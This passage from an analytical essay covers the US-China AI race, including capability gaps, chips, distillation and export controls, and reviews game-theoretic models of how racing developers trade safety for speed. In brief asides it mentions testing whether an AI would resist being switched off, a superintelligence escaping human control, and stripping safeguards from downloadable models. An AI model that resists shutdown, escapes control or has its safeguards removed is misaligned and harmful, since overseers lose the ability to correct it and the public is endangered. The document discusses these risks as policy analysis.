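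Some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open, but the best Chinese models have mostly been open and the best American ones closed. In Epoch's May data, for example, Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.1, below the open Kimi K2.6. As a result, the gap between open and closed models has been nearly the same as the gap between China and the United States. If China's leading developers stopped publishing their weights, the gap between open and closed models could widen while the gap between the countries stayed the same.

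Epoch can also score only released models, and the leading closed laboratories sometimes hold back their best ones, so the true American lead is probably larger than the measured one.

The gap may have widened since the summer. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports scores of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Artificial Analysis index, and forecasts that the lag will reach up to nine months. The nine-month figure is a trade publication's forecast, and Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests in a way that slightly disadvantaged Chinese models. Still, the article fits the private test results better than Bloomberg's 3 percent figure does.

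### Who leads in what AI needs

The United States has its clearest advantage in chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations per second, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 can do 50 quadrillion when running models. The Nvidia chip also moves data to and from its memory about five times as fast. China could try to compensate by using more chips, but its industry struggles to make enough of them for training, the consultant Paul Triolo says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

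More compute seems to help a developer reach a level of capability first more than it stops others from catching up. By Epoch's estimates, xAI used about 86 times as much compute to train Grok 4 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. Kimi came out six months later and scored slightly higher, 148.2 against 147.4. The estimate for Grok is speculative, but even if it is several times too high, Moonshot matched a frontier model with a small fraction of the compute. A follower can use better methods than the leader had and knows from the start what is possible.

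China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian argues that this matters less than it seems, because industry uses almost two thirds of Chinese power and electricity cannot replace missing chips. Abundant power does help China run less efficient chips cheaply.

The evidence on research is mixed. China accounts for 41 percent of top AI papers, according to Caixin Global, but the United States produced 50 notable models to China's 30. Many of the best Chinese researchers also work in America. Qian cites a study which found that 87 of 100 Chinese-born or Chinese-trained researchers at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. American laboratories offer more compute for experiments and pay roughly eight times as much as Chinese ones. They are also much larger. At the end of 2025, Anthropic employed about 20 times as many people as DeepSeek.

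The United States also leads in capital. Private investment in American AI was $285.9 billion, according to Stanford. In China, the developers of more than 1,100 language models are competing in a price war, and Bloomberg Intelligence thinks the industry could stay unprofitable until 2030. Zhipu's 2025 revenue was $105 million, according to CAISI. But Chinese developers can still raise money. Investors valued Zhipu at $7 billion when it went public in January 2026 and at $65 billion by July.

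China leads in industrial robots and is pushing to use AI throughout its economy, but neither does much to close the gap in frontier AI as long as Chinese developers lack the chips to train larger models.

### How the lead leaks

A competitor can learn a lot from seeing that something works. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and hid most of that reasoning from users. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which rivalled them, and published both the weights and a description of the method. To hide for longer that reasoning models worked, OpenAI would have had to keep them from its customers too. Published papers reveal more detail than a product does, and a laboratory gives up less by withholding them, although it may find it harder to recruit researchers who want to publish.

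Releasing a model's weights gives away even more, but this currently does little to reduce the American lead because American companies tend to release the weights of their weaker models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored 140.8 on Epoch's index. A month earlier, Alibaba had released an open model that scored 145.8. The most capable open models are now mostly Chinese, and American companies are free to study and build on them.

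Distillation is probably the most important leak that American developers can do something about. A developer sends a stronger model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that in September Anthropic said it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, and blamed developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. Moonshot denies that Kimi K3 owes its performance to distillation and credits changes in the model's design. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the accusation, but Reuters journalists who examined more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements also concluded that Chinese developers train on the answers of ChatGPT and other American models, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист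 OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026).

Distillation, or copying another model's answers, may not transfer every ability equally well. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi's poor hacking results. American models may refuse many hacking requests, which would leave fewer good answers to copy, but nobody has shown that this is the cause.

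American companies now detect and block suspicious accounts and hide more of their models' reasoning. A person familiar with Zhipu told Reuters that these defences had helped delay the company's next flagship model, GLM-5.5. GSMinfo reports that Moonshot responded by turning to Google's and Meta's models. The defences therefore work well only if every leading developer adopts them.

Espionage is harder to measure because successful spying can go undetected. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese firms, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. The theft of a frontier model's weights would be a far greater loss, but no such theft by China is publicly known. Laboratories can reduce the risk by restricting access to the weights and limiting how much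 data can leave their servers, but both measures slow down their own researchers.

Researchers who move to China also take knowledge with them. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, both returned from the United States. Such moves attract attention but are few, with 87 of 100 researchers staying in the United States. Making Chinese scientists feel unwelcome would be the surest way for Washington to increase the number who leave.

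Chinese companies can get American chips by buying them legally, smuggling them or renting them in other countries. Renting was legal for years and needs no secrecy, because the chips never enter China. Moonshot prefers to train in foreign data centres, and recently gave up a $150 million deal for access to Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to GSMinfo.

### Whether export controls preserve the lead

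On 19 November 2026 the United States moved to restrict Chinese companies' rental of computing power abroad. A new rule requires licences before data centres abroad can provide them with more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It also tightens licensing for chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which makes smuggling through those countries harder. Some operators that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

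Supporters of the controls can point to quick results. A person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the company could go from a major release every six months to one every 12 months or more if it lost all its foreign compute, and that data centres in China couldn't make up the shortage. The release of GLM-5.5 could slip into 2027. These predictions come from anonymous insiders, but they fit what Triolo says about Chinese chip production.

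A longer interval between releases would widen the average gap even if each new model caught up as much as before, because a developer falls further behind every month until its next release. Releasing every six months adds three months to its lag on average, and releasing every 12 months adds six. Moonshot's average lag would therefore grow by about three months. Other developers' lags should grow less, since many of them train partly on Chinese chips or on Nvidia chips inside China.

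Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that American efforts to block distillation mostly hurt post-training, the later stage that refines a model for particular tasks, so they delay updates in the near term. Cutting off Chinese labs' access to foreign compute, he said, hurts pre-training, the long first stage that gives a new flagship model its basic abilities.

Opponents reply that the controls push China to build its chip industry faster than it otherwise would. Recent evidence supports this. DeepSeek and Zhipu have been working with Huawei to use its chips, and DeepSeek is moving its software away from Nvidia's. Since foreign compute became harder to get, Moonshot has also planned to approach Chinese chipmakers. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence thinks that Chinese progress, including researchers' skill in adapting models to domestic hardware, raises doubts about the controls' usefulness.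 But Chinese models could have improved even faster if their developers had all the Nvidia chips they wanted, so this progress doesn't show that the controls failed.

In December 2025, Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licences case by case. Supporters argued that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia and take customers away from Huawei. This works only if the developers buy H200s instead of Chinese chips. While China can't make enough chips of its own, they will probably use both, so each H200 adds to the compute they can train with. Beijing at first held up the imports, which suggests that it also cared about protecting its chipmakers from competition. In the same year that it eased these sales, Washington made it harder for Chinese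 companies to rent advanced chips.

Much of the disagreement is about timing. The controls reduce China's access to compute now, while any boost they give its chip industry will take years to matter. People who expect AGI by 2030 will therefore tend to favour them, while those who expect a contest lasting decades have more reason to worry about strengthening Huawei. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. If they can, the controls will become much less effective sooner than their supporters hope.

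### How much time the lead buys

Suppose the American lead is seven months and Chinese developers keep improving at their present speed. If all American developers stopped, China would catch up in seven months. If they continued at half speed, the lead would last 14 months, and at three quarters of their normal speed it would last 28. In general, a lead of *L* months lasts *L*/(1 − *f*) months if the leader continues at a fraction *f* of its normal speed.

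Chinese developers might also slow down once they had fewer new American models to learn from. The lead would then last longer than the formula predicts, especially if Chinese developers depend on distillation as much as Anthropic believes. But nobody knows the true lead to within a month or two. A government that planned a seven-month stop but had only a four-month lead would finish three months behind.

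Some safety work slows the leader less. A company can finish a model and test it for weeks before release while its researchers start on the next one. AISI also regards the lead of four to seven months in cyber capabilities as time for defenders to repair their systems before anyone can download an equally capable model and remove its safeguards, and defenders may need all of that time. In October, Epoch's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 each.

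A single company could pause for much less than seven months before losing its lead. OpenAI, Google and Meta have models that score between Anthropic's 65 and Moonshot's 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, so if Anthropic alone stopped, these American rivals would overtake it long before Chinese companies did.

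## Why competitors in a race would choose less safety

A developer that uses its lead to work on safety may lose the race to one that doesn't. All the competitors know this, so each may take fewer precautions than it would alone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short mathematical model of this problem, and several later models extend it or challenge its results.

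### The rules of the race

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ with every value equally likely. Each team also picks a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Only the winner's safety level affects the risk, because the other teams never run their AI.

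The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Precautions can lower a team's score by at most 1. If μ is 10, most gaps in capability are too wide for a team to close by skipping precautions. If μ is 0.1, a team that takes no precautions always beats a team that takes all of them.

Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. A safe victory by a rival is worth something in between, the value of losing, *L*. Armstrong and colleagues write it as 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity towards its rivals. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. (The model leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.)

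Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

### How much safety the teams choose

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A laboratory can know exactly how many researchers and computers it has and still not know its capability, because it doesn't know how hard AI is to build or which approach will work. Since all *n* teams are equally ignorant, they choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*.

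If one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, ε, its score rises by ε and its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to the team on average, because its AI works with probability *s*. Losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The difference is *se*, so the team's expected gain from the higher chance of winning is ε*se*/μ. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case lowering safety raises the probability that its AI causes a disaster by ε. This reduces the team's expected payoff by ε/*n*.

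At the equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives

*s* = μ/(*ne*).

If the answer is more than 1, the teams choose full safety. This is the same formula that Armstrong and colleagues give.

With μ = 1, two teams that regard each other's victory as a disaster (*e* = 1) choose a safety level of 0.5, so the race has a 50 percent chance of ending in disaster. Five such teams choose 0.2, which raises the risk to 80 percent. Two teams with *e* = 0.5 choose full safety. These figures are not forecasts, because nobody knows how to measure μ for real AI developers.

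The two teams with *e* = 1 would both prefer a safer race. At the equilibrium, where both choose a safety level of 0.5, each has a 50 percent chance of winning and, if it wins, a 50 percent chance that its AI works, so its expected payoff is 0.25. If both chose full safety, each would get 0.5. But a team that secretly lowered its safety from 1 to 0.9 would win 59.5 percent of the time and get about 0.54. Its rival has the same incentive, so they keep undercutting each other until they reach 0.5. From there, a team that changed its safety level alone would get less than 0.25, with a payoff of 0.238 at 0.4 and 0.243 at 0.6.

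More teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win. Cutting corners on safety improves a team's chances by the same amount however many rivals it has, but the extra risk of disaster matters to the team only if it wins. A team with four equal rivals has a one-in-five chance of winning.

### How the dominance claim raises the risk

In this model, the dominance claim implies high enmity. If the winner gains lasting superiority, losing is worth very little, so *L* is close to 0 and *e* is close to 1. On the weak version of the claim, the loser gives up only some markets and influence. *L* might then be 0.9 and *e* 0.1, in which case even five teams choose full safety when μ = 1. The same teams with the same technology could therefore face no risk or an 80 percent risk, depending on how bad they think, rightly or wrongly, losing would be.

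Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, distinguish two sources of enmity, existing rivalry and the amount of power the technology brings. They presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Nazi Germany. But even bitter rivals have little reason to cut corners on safety when developing a new fighter jet, because the loser is only slightly worse off. Vladimir Putin gave an extreme estimate of the power AI would bring when he said in 2017 that the leader in AI "will be the ruler of the world".

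But *e* measures how losing compares with disaster, so a competitor can hate its rival and still have a low *e* if the disaster is bad enough. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, gives the example of the physicist Arthur Compton, who helped lead the Manhattan Project. When Compton first heard that an atomic explosion might ignite the oceans, he thought it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. That view puts *e* near 0, even with Hitler as the rival. Compton later accepted a risk of up to about three in a million, and the project continued. So a government that believes the dominance claim has a reason to gamble with safety only if it also thinks that domination by its rival would be nearly as bad as the disaster it is risking. Few people who thought about it would say that domination is nearly as bad as human extinction.

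### Whether it is safer not to know

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the race is more dangerous when teams are better informed. If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x*/(*ne* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Strong teams can then be careful, while weak teams take more risks.

If every team's capability is public, the gap between the top two teams, Δ, determines the risk. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the runner-up has to set its own safety level just below *s* − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of about *s* − Δ, whereas letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the runner-up. The two options are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it. With a gap of 0.2 and *e* = 1, the leader accepts an 80 percent risk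 of disaster.

The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster, before anyone knows how capable the teams will turn out to be:

| Race | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

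In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own skill nor their rivals'. If teams that know their own skill also learn their rivals', the risk rises in the last row and falls in the third. When skill matters more (μ = 2), two teams are seldom both weak enough to skimp on safety for that reason alone, but they are more often close enough in skill to skimp for fear of losing.

Emery-Xu and colleagues show that this result also depends on how much luck matters. In the original model the highest score always wins, but in their version, with two states, a state that leads by *d* points wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as *m* grows it approaches the original model. With μ = 1.44 and *e* = 0.9, making capabilities public lowers the risk when *m* is below about 6 and raises it when *m*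 is higher. At *m* = 6, a state that gave up a tenth of a point of safety would beat an otherwise equal rival 65 percent of the time.

Decisiveness probably rises as a technology gets closer to completion. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ran from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would help. Scientists on all sides were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments could forecast roughly how long the work would take, and the United States spent far more money on speeding it up. If AI follows the same course, sharing information about capabilities would help most in the early years and could become risky near the end.

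Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to catch up, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. The case shows how a false belief about being behind can speed up a race. It is weaker evidence about safety, because a country can build more missiles without making each one more dangerous.

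### When more competitors make the race worse

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety delays AGI but lowers the probability of "doom", a catastrophe for everyone. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Bueno de Mesquita is dean, the model assumes that firms expect enormous value from being first and that AGI could be catastrophic if they develop or deploy it unsafely.

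If the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its own into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to bring doom. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, the firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a firm values winning safely at 1, losing safely at 0, and doom at −3. If AGI has a 30 percent chance of causing doom, building it alone is worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so a firm without rivals wouldn't build it. But if a rival is going to build AGI anyway, staying out is worth −0.9, because doom would harm the firm even if it stayed out. Joining the race might raise the chance of doom to 35 percent while giving the firm an even chance of winning. That is worth 0.5 × 0.65 − 0.35 × 3, or about −0.73, which is still better than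 staying out. This could explain why an executive who sincerely fears AGI would still spend billions building it.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. In a crowded race it also makes doom more likely, but with few enough firms it can make doom less likely, because they put some of the extra resources into safety. A limit on compute could therefore make doom more likely in an industry with only a few developers. Dziuda suggests that a government might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they have enough resources for both safety and new capabilities.

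Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that three other policies can help in some circumstances. Firms can merge, which leaves fewer of them to outpace one another. A firm can commit to a slower, safer approach, and if its rivals believe it, they should slow down too. A government can start its own cautious AGI project, which offers a safer route to AGI and encourages private firms to take more care. In the model, firms also have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a rule that binds everyone lets each firm be careful without falling behind.

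Gan (2026) models a race between three AI laboratories in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. When one laboratory adopts the pace that would be best for all three, the others slow only part of the way to that pace, and the risk falls much less than it would under a common rule. The US government could let American laboratories merge, but it can't merge them with Chinese ones, so the race between the countries would still have at least two competitors.

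Competitors could even be most reckless when there are only two of them, if the prize is small compared with the catastrophe. In Polborn's earlier model, every competitor ends up with a working AI, and the least safe one determines the risk for everyone. The benefit of loosening one's precautions is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², where *N* is the number of competitors. This is 0.25 for two competitors, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten. The benefit falls because a small gain in strength is less likely to change who wins when there are more competitors.

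Polborn reaches the opposite conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues because he makes a different assumption about when carelessness does harm. In their model, a team's carelessness does harm only if that team wins, which is unlikely in a crowded race. In his, the most careless competitor endangers everyone, including itself, whether or not it wins, so it can't ignore the danger however many rivals it has. Which model fits the United States and China better depends on whether the loser's AI would also be dangerous.

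In his model, all the competitors also end up taking the same level of precautions. The one that values winning most limits how strict that level can be, because it has the most to gain from loosening its own. If a small advantage in strength is likely enough to decide the contest, they all take the minimum precautions, even if enmity is low and each values winning far less than it fears catastrophe.

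### Precautions that cost nothing

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every gain in safety reduces speed by an equal amount. Many real precautions don't fit this assumption. For example, a company that sells AI agents has to stop them from deleting customers' files, and doing so also makes the product better. Competition should encourage precautions that customers notice, so the model applies better to those they don't, such as months of testing to find out whether an AI would resist being switched off.

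Laboratories could also do more safety work without doing less capability research. In Gan's model, a laboratory divides its compute between serving customers, making its AI more capable and making it safer, so it could move compute to safety by serving fewer customers. But this reduces the risk less than slowing down does. In his main example, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe on the way. Making each of them raise the share of its compute used for safety from 5 to 25 percent lowers the risk to 54 percent. Limiting research at all three, which stretches the period to 69 months, lowers it to 4 percent.

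The difference arises because safety researchers in this model learn more as time passes, even without extra compute. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the percentages illustrate his argument and do not measure the real danger. If he is roughly right about how safety research works, though, the most important thing competitors give up is time, and a laboratory could race dangerously without cutting its safety budget.

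### What happens if several competitors can win

RAND considers the possibility that early leads in AGI will erode as rivals imitate them. If they do, the follower loses less by coming second, so enmity is lower and the original model predicts a safer race. Under that model, reasons to doubt that the winner will dominate are also reasons to expect more caution.

But a world with several powerful AI systems has several possible sources of disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a race in which the loser's precautions also affect the chance of disaster. Because some of the danger then comes from its rival, each state benefits less from its own caution and takes less care. Suppose neither state knows its capability, *e* and μ are both 1, and the highest score always wins. If the loser's safety matters as much as the winner's, their formula gives a safety level of 0.25, compared with 0.5 when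 only the winner's matters. The chance of disaster rises from 50 to 75 percent.

Gan tries to separate the harm done by the contest for first place from the harm done by sharing the danger. When he removes the contest first, more than 90 percent of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule disappears. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the difference, or 44 percent in a version where racing has a 25 percent chance of catastrophe. These shares depend partly on an assumption about the strength of the contest, which he sets so that laboratories choose to put half of their compute into research. He therefore attributes to the contest any speed that the other forces can't explain.

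In another case in his model, every laboratory publishes its discoveries immediately, so nobody can get ahead and all of them slow to the pace of the common rule without being forced to. China's open-weight developers fall far short of this, since they publish finished models but keep some of their research private. The leading American laboratories publish less than they do.

### A race in which competitors can respond

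The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once and then find out who has won. Real developers can watch each other for years, slow down and speed up again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can do this. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability stays at or below the level that safety research can handle. Above that level, a disaster that would end both firms' profits forever could happen at any time.

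How the firms behave depends on how dangerous it is to advance faster than safety research. If the danger is low, they race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can settle into "pacing", advancing only as fast as safety research. In between, either outcome is possible and may depend on what each firm expects the other to do.

Suppose the firms' profits would grow by 10 percent a year if both raced and by 5 percent if both advanced only as fast as safety research. Both would be better off holding back if racing carried a constant risk of disaster above 5 percent a year, because they would give up five points of growth to avoid a larger risk of losing everything. But either firm could still have a reason to race, since it would take profits from its rival by moving ahead. Holding back is easier to sustain when safety research is faster or firms are more patient.

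In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy is harmful. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so breaking away becomes more tempting. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance was safest, but in their model no team can react to a rival's moves. The argument for openness seems more relevant to the United States and China, whose developers compete over many generations of models. Fudenberg and Koh's model is about firms, but they think its results might also apply to the two countries.

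A state that is behind may also prefer to wait. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of when states deploy technologies before learning how to limit the risks, finds that a laggard waits to deploy a technology until it has caught up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. China is a very capable laggard, so its caution would depend more on how hostile the two countries are to each other.

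### Who suffers from a disaster

Teams in the original model, where a disaster hits everyone, take less care than they would if it ruined only the team that caused it. In the earlier example with *e* = 1 and μ = 1, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5. If a disaster instead ruins only the team that caused it, the other team is free to build its own AI safely, which is worth 1. Losing the race is then less bad, because the winner may destroy itself. Repeating the derivation with this change gives 2*s* − 1 = 1/2, so both teams choose a safety level of 0.75. A shared disaster removes this reason for caution, because a careful team suffers from its rival's mistakes as much as from its own.

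Some accidents mainly harm the country responsible. When a Soviet biological weapons laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax, the victims were Soviet citizens. An AI failure that shut down a country's own power grid would be similar, and fear of it should restrain that country's government even in a race. But if a superintelligence escaped human control, the harm would probably spread to other countries.

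Governments may also disagree about how bad a shared disaster would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that autocracies might mind it less than democracies, since democracies tend to take more care to avoid casualties in war. In their model, a democracy racing an autocracy chooses less safety than it would against another democracy, because its rival takes fewer precautions. Extending the wartime pattern to AI is a guess, and a government of either kind could be careless.

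## When racing is rational if safety is uncertain

Unlike the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a government can't set the exact safety level of its country's AI. It can either race, pushing its developers to build the most powerful AI as fast as they can, or hold back, accepting slower progress in exchange for more testing and safety research. Either can be rational, depending on what the rival does and on two unknowns: how bad losing would be and how much danger racing adds.

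### A game for two states

The payoffs are the same as in Armstrong and colleagues' model: 1 for a state's own safe victory, 0 for a disaster and *L* for a safe victory by its rival. A state's *L* is 0.2 if its leaders would find a safe victory by their rival exactly as attractive as a gamble with a 20 percent chance of winning safely and an 80 percent chance of disaster. Leaders who believe the dominance claim might value the two equally. Those who believe only the weak version would refuse the gamble, and their *L* might be 0.8.

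Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of disaster is 5 percent if both states hold back, 20 percent if one races and 40 percent if both race. A state that races alone wins 90 percent of the time, and otherwise the two have equal chances. An outcome is worth the chance of avoiding disaster times the average value of winning and losing, weighted by their odds. With *L* at 0.2, each state gets 0.95 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.57 if both hold back. A state that races alone gets 0.8 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.736.

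The last column of the table changes one assumption by treating a lone racer as being as dangerous as two, so the risk is 40 percent if either state races.

| What a state gets if | *L* = 0.2 | *L* = 0.8 | *L* = 0.2, lone racer as dangerous as two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.57 | 0.855 | 0.57 |
| It races alone | 0.736 | 0.784 | 0.552 |
| It holds back alone | 0.224 | 0.656 | 0.168 |
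| Both race | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

With *L* at 0.2 and the original risks, racing is better whatever the rival does. If the rival holds back, racing yields 0.736 instead of 0.57, and if the rival races, it yields 0.36 instead of 0.224. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states race and get 0.36, although both would have preferred the 0.57 they would get if both held back. Promises to hold back are worth little, since each state would gain by breaking its promise even if it was sure that the other would keep its own.

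With *L* at 0.8, the technology is just as dangerous, but holding back is now better whatever the rival does. Even if its rival were racing, a state that joined in would double the risk of disaster to avoid a tolerable defeat.

If *L* is 0.2 and a lone racer is as dangerous as two, each state prefers to hold back if the other does (0.57 against 0.552) and to race if the other races (0.36 against 0.168). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Both states can hold back without anyone forcing them, but only if they trust each other, and in this example they need a great deal of trust. Compared with racing, holding back leaves a state 0.018 better off if its rival also holds back and 0.192 worse off if the rival races, so it is the better choice only if the chance of the rival racing is below about 9 percent.

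So the same two countries with the same technology could be in a prisoner's dilemma or in no dilemma at all, depending on how bad they believe losing would be. With the original risks, racing is always better if *L* is below about 0.52, and holding back is always better if it is above about 0.62. Between those values, each state wants to do the opposite of its rival, a game known as chicken. Even a government that minds losing does better to hold back if it thinks a safe victory by its rival would be somewhat closer to winning than to disaster.

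A state can also raise its own *L* by preparing to lose. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make avoiding a strategic disaster its priority, rather than trying to win the race or slow it. The country would do this partly by making its AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. A country that could survive its rival's victory in reasonable shape would have less reason to take risks to prevent it.

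### RAND's models of the race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), applies the prisoner's dilemma to two countries developing AGI. The first country to develop it gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either country accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger. A country that keeps to its normal pace while its rival accelerates has a probability *x*, less than one half, of finishing first.

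Suppose the rival keeps to its normal pace. By accelerating, a country raises its chance of finishing first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, which is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), and it pays *c*. The countries are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If *c* is larger than the gain, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the same structure as the stag hunt. With *A* = 1, *B* = 0.2 and *x* = 0.1, the gain is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. If second place is worth 0.8 instead of 0.2, the gain falls to 0.08, so a much smaller danger is enough to make mutual restraint stable.

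In this model a country always wants to accelerate if it expects its rival to. The model assumes that one accelerating country is as dangerous as two, so holding back once the rival has accelerated doesn't make anybody safer. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the model's limitations. It seems too pessimistic if the careful country still has a fair chance of finishing first with a safer system.

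Another version of the model runs over many rounds, and AGI may arrive in any of them. If one country accelerates, both accelerate from then on, so a country that cheats gets a head start of only one round. Suppose AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, and the countries get the same benefit from their existing AI at either pace. The gain from cheating then shrinks from 0.32 to 0.032, because the head start helps only if AGI arrives in that round. With *c* at 0.2, countries that would race in a single round could hold back in this longer game. But if AGI had a 90 percent chance of arriving in the next round, the gain would be 0.288 and they would race. Countries therefore find it harder to hold back when they believe AGI is very close, even if the technology is no more dangerous.

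Restraint also depends on detecting cheating in time. By the same arithmetic, a country that could accelerate in secret for ten rounds would have a 65 percent chance of reaching the end of the race before its rival responded, so cheating would again be to its advantage.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, is more pessimistic. In its basic game, the United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that might come with a breakthrough, each of which makes the competition fiercer. The two countries could have reason to cooperate against the spread of the technology only when Root includes existential and systemic risks that build up over time, such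 as misuse and misalignment.

Repetition can support restraint in one of the two RAND papers and makes matters worse in the other. In both, a large enough shared danger can make cooperation rational, but neither paper can show how large the real danger is.

### If both states could stop

In the game in the table, somebody builds powerful AI even if both states hold back. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post by a writer who teaches philosophy, considers a complete stop, in which nobody builds superintelligence. Set the value of that outcome at 0. Winning is worth *W*, disaster is worth −*D*, and the chance of disaster if anyone builds superintelligence is *q*. Building it alone while the rival stops is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. This is negative, so that stopping is better, if

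*q* > *W*/(*W* + *D*).

If disaster is as bad as winning is good, a mutual stop is stable only if the risk of disaster exceeds 50 percent. That threshold falls to 10 percent if disaster is nine times as bad, and to 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. According to the post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 percent or more. If they believe those estimates and think disaster is at least nine times as bad as winning is good, they should not describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma.

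The value of losing doesn't appear in this threshold, because nobody loses if both states stop. It still affects how much they have to trust each other. Suppose the risk of disaster is 20 percent, winning is worth 1 and disaster is worth −9. If losing is worth −1, a state should keep to the stop as long as it thinks its rival is less than 56 percent likely to build. If losing is worth −5, the limit falls to 29 percent. Fear of losing can therefore lead a state to abandon a stop that both states want.

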